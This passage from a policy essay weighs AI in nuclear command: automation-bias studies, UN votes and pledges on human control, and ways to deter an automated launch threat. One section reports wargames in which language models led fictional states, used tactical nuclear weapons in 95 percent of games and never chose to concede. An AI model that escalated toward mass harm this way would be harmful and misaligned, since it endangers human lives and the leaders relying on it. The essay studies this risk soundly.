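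Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, follow such advice. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with pictures of aircraft, they did ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

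People changed their answers about 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 percent for people who had more, then fell to 16 percent for those who had the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, until they learn enough to understand its limits.

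The results are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was often right. Participants also got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than chance, and someone who is mostly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time and the public 11.6 percent. The figures in the paper's summary tables are higher, at 14 and 23 percent, but by either measure the cadets were much less easily swayed. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing,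 while the public made almost no distinction.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may help officers trust AI appropriately, but skill at the task could explain part of the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

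A nuclear warning officer is in a harder position than the cadets, who could practise and learn at once whether they were right. An officer may spend a whole career without seeing a real attack. A system's good safety record could also make him less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Petrov doubted Oko partly because it had been unreliable. An officer whose system had given no false alarms in twenty years would have less reason to doubt it, even though the first alarm from a single sensor like the one in the example would probably be false.

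Depp and Scharre add that nobody can passively watch a machine for hours and then be relied on to notice a fault and take control at once. The wording on the screen also matters. If software detects signs that a crew is fuelling a missile, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the software found and may prompt an officer to look for more evidence, while "preparing to launch" includes a conclusion about what the crew will do next.

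To check the machine effectively, an officer also needs information from another source. If he sees only the display that would trigger the launch, he will usually be wrong when the display is wrong. Slemon and Petrov both had other knowledge to compare with the alarm, and in 1979 the officers could call the sensor stations.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other research puts large language models in the role of national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear-armed states in a crisis, such as a contest over resources or a fear that the other side would strike first. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged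 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Nuclear threats and strikes also worked poorly as coercion, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of them.

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most. It seemed cautious in games without a deadline, where it rarely crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, but it crossed that threshold in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the story, because only some scenarios had deadlines.

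Payne also built accidents into the games. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only the model that had chosen the original action knew this was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and an accident turned it into all-out war. The accidents led to all-out war because the model's choices were already near the top of the list.

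Payne describes earlier studies with similar findings. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests a wider range of decisions, including nuclear proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

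None of this shows how often an automated launch system would fire by mistake. The system in the Estonian scenario would launch when its conditions were met, whereas the models chose from 30 options and were trying to win a contest in which nobody could die. Some prompts also told the models their opportunity might not come again. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Twenty-one games are also too few to give precise rates, and companies have since released newer models.

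The games are more relevant if a government uses a language model to interpret events for a leader or a launch system. Sensors may be unable to tell whether a target has obeyed a complicated demand, so designers might want a model that could read intelligence reports and judge whether it has. They would then need to know whether a deadline changed the model's judgement, and Payne's results suggest that ordinary tests could miss such a change.

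### Could automation make accidents less likely?

Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained soldiers make fatal mistakes, and that algorithms might prevent some of these. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call rejecting a machine's good advice *algorithm aversion*.

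Human error justifies giving officers better information, but it doesn't justify removing their veto. An officer who rejects a real warning may delay retaliation, but a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate later, whereas an automated system that accepts a false warning starts a nuclear war. A government with secure forces should therefore tolerate many rejections of real warnings to avoid launching on a false one.

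Horowitz also argues that many warnings about nuclear AI assume militaries will behave carelessly. Military caution does make hasty automation less likely, at least in countries where officers can object. But even a careful military can't learn much about very rare failures from testing. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, engineers would have to run it for about 82 years without a false alarm. Simulations are much faster, but they include only the conditions their designers thought to include.

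Careful organisations can also create new ways to fail. In his theory of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that when a system is complex and its parts are closely linked, small faults will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways. The 1979 alarm fits this theory, because the false data came from a simulation meant to help the warning system work properly. Horowitz leaves open how far the theory applies to nuclear AI. Someone who thinks the world avoided accidental war mainly through luck will worry more about added complexity than someone who credits planning and training.

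The best case for AI in this field is that it could give leaders more time to decide. If software recognised a launch a minute sooner, a president with ten minutes to decide would have eleven. It might also show more quickly that a warning was false. But officers would have to trust the software enough to use it. Horowitz expects them to trust it too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and only later about the right amount. While they trusted it too little, they might ignore a correct report that no attack was under way.

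These benefits depend on a person making the final decision. If the same software also launched the missiles, recognising an attack a minute sooner would not give anyone more time to think, and it would make a mistaken launch happen a minute sooner.

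## What have governments promised, and what could they do?

At least five nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons: the United States, France, Britain, China and India. Russia has made no such promise. The promises include no way to check that states keep them, and some are vague enough that a leader could switch on the system in the Estonian scenario and claim to have kept his word. Governments worried about automated threats therefore have to consider what else might discourage an invader.

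### The promises on record

The fullest American promise is in the Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy that the Biden administration published in October 2022. The review said the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar promise that summer in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members to do without nuclear weapons.

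A posture review doesn't bind later presidents, who could withdraw this promise, but the Trump administration has repeated it. On 31 October 2025 a French diplomat spoke at the United Nations for all three countries. According to France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), they restated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on using nuclear weapons.

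China's promise is narrower. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the decision, but not the warning data that inform it or the steps that carry it out.

In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, the US Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The declaration has no penalty or funding restriction attached. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to ban federal spending on launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

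### A resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that NC3 systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico's representative told other delegates that it would create no new process or mechanism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the Assembly's disarmament committee.

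The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations press summary lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic among the opponents. The other six opponents were nuclear-armed states. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the remaining three nuclear-armed states abstained.

| State | Vote | Does the resolution quote a promise by this state? | Reason given to the committee |
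|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Yes | Too little about the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | No | Too early; no shared definitions; a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | No | None in their speeches on 30 October and 3 November |
| China | Abstained | Yes | None in its speech on 30 October |
| India | Abstained | No | Needs more study; AI might improve NC3 |
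| Pakistan | Abstained | No | None in its speech on 30 October |

The votes are a poor guide to what each government would do with its own weapons. France, Britain and the United States opposed a text that quotes their own promises. Other governments shared their complaint about balance, including Australia, which voted in favour, and Japan, which abstained. The American vote probably had another cause. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects it to Washington's general opposition to international controls on AI. At the same session, the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI that it had supported a year earlier. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that American diplomats called it a step towards "a global governance regime".

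India abstained even though it accepts the main principle. Its representative said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that states did not yet agree on what some of the concepts meant, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but raised a similar problem, as it thought the text ignored what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons.

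In UN documents, "nuclear-weapon States" usually means the five that the NPT recognises. The resolution quotes promises by four of them, so its call for new policies applies mainly to Russia, the fifth. The other four still need to do more, because the resolution also asks for policies that put human control into practice.

### Russia and North Korea

Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has not promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, and its conduct at the United Nations supports this. Before the committee's vote in 2025, the Russian representative argued that AI and nuclear weapons should be discussed as part of strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states. He said that any commitment would be "speculative" without agreed definitions of AI and human control. In November 2026 Russia won committee approval for its own resolution on governing AI, by 79 votes to 57.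 Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the text leaves out military uses.

Russia is right that states have not agreed on definitions, but it doesn't need their agreement to make a promise about its own weapons. Without defining AI, it could promise that no Russian nuclear weapon will launch unless a person orders it after an attack has been detected.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine says that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This doesn't exclude automation, because a president who had switched on an automated system could say that he had already made the decision. But the absence of a promise to keep humans involved isn't evidence that Russia plans such a system. By most accounts, the Soviet Union kept a crew in Perimeter's bunker without promising to.

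North Korea has come closest to promising the opposite. Under a law it adopted in 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. "Automatically" may mean that officers would act on standing orders, which would be pre-delegation. But the law still publicly threatens automatic retaliation to protect the leadership from decapitation.

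### Little progress in 2026

Governments had several chances to go further in 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so it produced no agreed commitment on AI or any other subject. In June the United Nations held its first meeting devoted to military AI, a three-day exchange in Geneva. Klare (2026), writing for the Arms Control Association, reports that the United States did not attend.

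The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September. They could use it to work out what they meant in Lima by human control.

The General Assembly had also put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for its autumn session. On 19 October India told the disarmament committee that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A year earlier India had said they "would". The earlier wording describes India's own practice, while "should" can also apply to other countries. A change of one verb is weak evidence, but it makes India a more plausible supporter of a shared rule.

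### What "human control" leaves open

If warning software reports an attack, recommends a response and gives the president two minutes to accept it, a president who presses "approve" has kept the promise made in Lima, because a human made the decision. This is true even if he could not check the report and never seriously considered refusing.

Critics already see this problem in conventional war. The *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, discusses Lavender and Gospel, targeting tools that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. They count as "decision support" because a person has to approve each target, but outsiders know little about how often people reject the recommendations or whether they understand them. Project Ploughshares warns that approval can become "rubber-stamping" and has the same concern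 about nuclear command.

The promises also differ in what they would forbid. The table applies a plain reading of each one to three arrangements.

| Promise | A president approves a machine's recommendation in two minutes | A bunker crew launches after losing contact with the leaders | A president switches on a system that later fires by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, India: humans control or take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
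| France, Britain and the United States: human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Allowed if people also helped to assess the warning | Allowed | Forbidden |
| General Assembly: human control and oversight of NC3 | Probably allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless a person can still stop the launch |

An invader would use the third arrangement. Under the shorter promises, its owner could argue that he made the decision when he chose the trigger and turned the system on. The French, British and American wording excludes this defence because it also requires people to help carry out the decision, and in the Estonian scenario only the computer does that. China and the United States would close the largest gap in their statement by adding the word "executing".

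The General Assembly's demand for human control covers every NC3 system, but its sentence about decisions that a system starts by itself covers only systems with AI. A simple rule that fires a missile when a radar detects aircraft may not count as AI, so that sentence may not cover it.

Closing these gaps would still leave the problem of the two-minute approval. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Talks on autonomous weapons show how slow that can be. SIPRI reports that in 2025 negotiators paid particular attention to the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but still had no agreed definition of the weapons.

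A useful safeguard would set testable conditions. A government could require that the person approving a launch has information from a source the software doesn't use, and that nothing launches unless that person acts. It could also put false alarms into drills and count how often officers reject them. If officers rejected all of 30 false alarms, the government could be 95 percent confident that they would accept fewer than about one in ten. This would be better evidence of human control than a signature on a screen, but it is weak assurance for nuclear war, and officers who suspect a drill may behave differently.

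Such tests matter more as militaries rely more on software. In his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball fears that greater speed will weaken human oversight of both war plans and launch decisions. A president may keep full control of the final decision but still have to choose among plans that nobody examined closely.

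### Could a treaty ban these systems?

A treaty could ban nuclear launch without a human order given at the time, but states would struggle to verify compliance. Inspectors under earlier arms treaties could count missiles and bombers, which are large and hard to replace quickly. But an automated launch system may use the same missiles as before, and its owner could install the program after the inspectors left.

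Inspectors could look for physical barriers instead. They might check that each missile launches only if two people turn keys, or that no cable connects the warning computers to the launch circuits. But a state might need to automate only one launcher to make a believable threat. Suppose it has 500 launchers and inspectors visit 50 at random. If one is automated, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting it. If ten are, they have about a 65 percent chance of visiting at least one, and they would still have to recognise the automation when they saw it. Few governments would let foreigners examine launch circuits, and inspectors could not reach submarines at sea.

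States are also unlikely to agree to a ban soon. They haven't agreed on binding rules even for autonomous conventional weapons, which are less secret than nuclear command. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted such rules in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks work by consensus, and the members agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028.

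Even a treaty that every nuclear-armed state had joined might not restrain an invader. The UN Charter already forbids both an invasion of Estonia and the threat of force to protect that invasion. A leader willing to break those rules would probably also break a rule about launch software. A ban would have more influence years earlier, when governments decide which systems to fund and engineers decide what to build, because a later leader couldn't switch on a system that no one had developed.

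### Why make a promise that nobody can verify?

The usual objection to an unverifiable promise is that honest states keep it while dishonest ones cheat. The standard example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it while running an enormous secret weapons programme.

That example is less discouraging for rules against automated coercion. The Soviet Union could gain from secretly breaking the convention because a biological weapon can be used even if nobody else knows it exists. A leader can use an automated system to coerce NATO only by announcing it, so other governments would learn without inspectors that he had broken his promise or was pretending to have broken it. A rule could forbid claiming to have such a system as well as having one, so that a bluffer would also break it.

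Secret systems for retaliation are a harder case, because their owner may not want to reveal them before an attack. But a state that keeps its promise not to build an automated launch system loses little if a rival secretly builds one, because a country with secure nuclear forces does not need such a system. Giving up half its missiles in exchange for a rival's promise would be much riskier.

Unverified promises have also changed what states do. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar measures. Both countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections, though outsiders later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. The arrangement worked as well as it did because both governments already wanted to withdraw these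 weapons.

A promise may help most inside the government that makes it. Officials can cite it when somebody proposes automation, and officers can cite it when they object to an order. Other states can cite it too. If China has said that humans must control nuclear decisions, NATO can point to that statement when asking China to condemn a Russian threat based on an automated launch system. Russia would then have to consider that China might agree.

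The main danger is that a government might treat the Lima statement as proof that its adversary will never automate nuclear launch, and then fail to prepare. Vague wording increases this danger, because a state can change its practice a great deal without admitting that it has broken its promise.

### Laws and sanctions

Domestic law restrains some countries much more than others. An American ban on spending could stop a programme like the one Lowther and McGiffin propose, because the armed forces would need years of funding from Congress to build it. A president who wanted to go ahead would have to find a way around the ban or persuade Congress to repeal it. A Russian law would do little to restrain a president who dominates parliament and the courts.

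The countries that such laws restrain best are therefore not the ones most likely to invade a neighbour in the way Schwartz and Horowitz describe. The laws would still reduce the risk of an accident with an American or British system, and they would make it harder for Moscow to justify its own system as a response to theirs.

A group of states could use sanctions to influence foreign governments, announcing in advance the penalties for building an automated launch system or claiming to have switched one on. The earlier example suggests that this could deter a secure leader. With a 2 percent risk of an accident, he expects to gain only 10 units even if the target is certain to yield, so a sanction that imposed a loss of 10 units would remove the whole gain.

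For the desperate leader who expects to lose 300 by doing nothing, the same sanction raises the chance of success he needs only from about 37 percent to 39 percent. An invader would also expect heavy sanctions for the invasion itself, and once other countries have stopped trading with him, they have little left to threaten him with.

Sanctions have two further difficulties. Punishing a government for building a system requires evidence that it has built one, and intelligence agencies may have only a disputed report. Punishing the announcement instead may make it more convincing, because a leader who accepts a large penalty to make a claim seems more serious than one who can make it without penalty, as in Fearon's account of sinking costs. Such sanctions would still discourage many bluffs, but the claims that remained would be more frightening.

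The timing of a penalty matters more than its severity, because a penalty for early testing or procurement would affect a government that still had something to lose and could cancel the project quietly. Penalties would have little effect on Russia unless China and India took part, and neither has offered to.

### More secure nuclear forces

Governments that trust their forces to survive an attack have less reason to build a dead hand, so better protected submarines, mobile missiles and command links could remove one motive for automation. The United States could also reassure its rivals by limiting weapons and plans that threaten their leaders. It would have to accept that those rivals could retaliate more reliably, a position that is hard to defend in domestic politics.

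This remedy would do little to restrain an invader whose reason for automating is not fear of decapitation. Making Russia's forces more secure would not reduce the value of an automated threat over Estonia. Making American or British forces more secure would not change the threat much either, because Russia already expects retaliation if it uses nuclear weapons against them.

Strengthening nuclear forces can also mean enlarging them. Kimball argues that every nuclear-armed state already has more than enough weapons for deterrence. He also warns that the American and Russian arsenals could grow for the first time in decades, now that New START has expired. If a state adds accurate missiles to protect its ability to retaliate, its rival may see a greater ability to strike first and become more interested in automation. Spending on communications and on hiding existing forces carries less of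 that risk.

### Planning an answer before the threat comes

Allied planning is the remedy most likely to affect a leader who is already willing to invade, because it changes his chance of success. The secure leader in the example has to be about 98 percent sure that NATO will yield before he turns the system on, so even a one-in-twenty chance of defiance should persuade him to leave it off. A bluffer has to be only about 43 percent sure, so preparations would have to make defiance much more likely to discourage him.

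Planning could also make the threat less of a shock. Downes and Glaser found that governments are more likely to resist a nuclear threat they expected. NATO leaders who had discussed a Russian threat involving an automated launch system in an exercise would at least know which questions to ask. They could decide in advance which agencies would judge whether the system was on, and what the alliance would do if those agencies disagreed.

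Governments could also prepare responses that wouldn't trigger a launch under the announced conditions, such as arms deliveries or a blockade. If the invader widened those conditions to cover these responses, he would run a greater risk of a mistaken launch.

It would also help if NATO told Russia's leader privately that it will treat any automatic launch as his own order. He could not then expect milder retaliation by blaming a computer. NATO would have to be careful about promising more than this. If it publicly vowed to attack regardless of what the machine did, it would give up its ability to back down just as Russia was giving up its own.

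Preparation can make nuclear war more likely if it persuades allies to defy a system that turns out to be real. Suppose that without planning there is a 10 percent chance that an invader activates a system, and a 20 percent chance that NATO would then defy it. The chance of both is 2 percent. If planning doubles the chance of defiance to 40 percent, the combined risk falls to 1.6 percent if planning also cuts the chance of activation to 4 percent, but rises to 2.4 percent if it cuts that chance only to 6 percent. Plans should therefore help leaders judge the danger and find safer responses, and leave the decision to defy until leaders know what they face.

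Conventional defence avoids much of this trade-off. If Estonian and allied troops could hold the invader near the border for several weeks, he would have seized little land that an automated threat could protect, and NATO could deny him a quick victory without deciding whether the automated system was real. This defence also works against an ordinary nuclear threat or a bluff. However, it is expensive and does less for a country outside the alliance.

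These preparations may not be enough for a leader who thinks defeat will kill him. The allies could also reduce what he expects to lose by leaving the system off. In the example, cutting that loss from 300 units to 100 raises the chance of success he needs from about 37 to 77 percent, far more than the sanction did. The allies might offer a ceasefire that lets his army withdraw, or an assurance that nobody will march on his capital. A country he had just invaded would find such an offer hard to accept, and other leaders might learn that a doomsday machine can get them better terms when they are losing a war. The allies would do better to debate how much to offer before an invasion than during the few days when their aircraft might trigger a launch.
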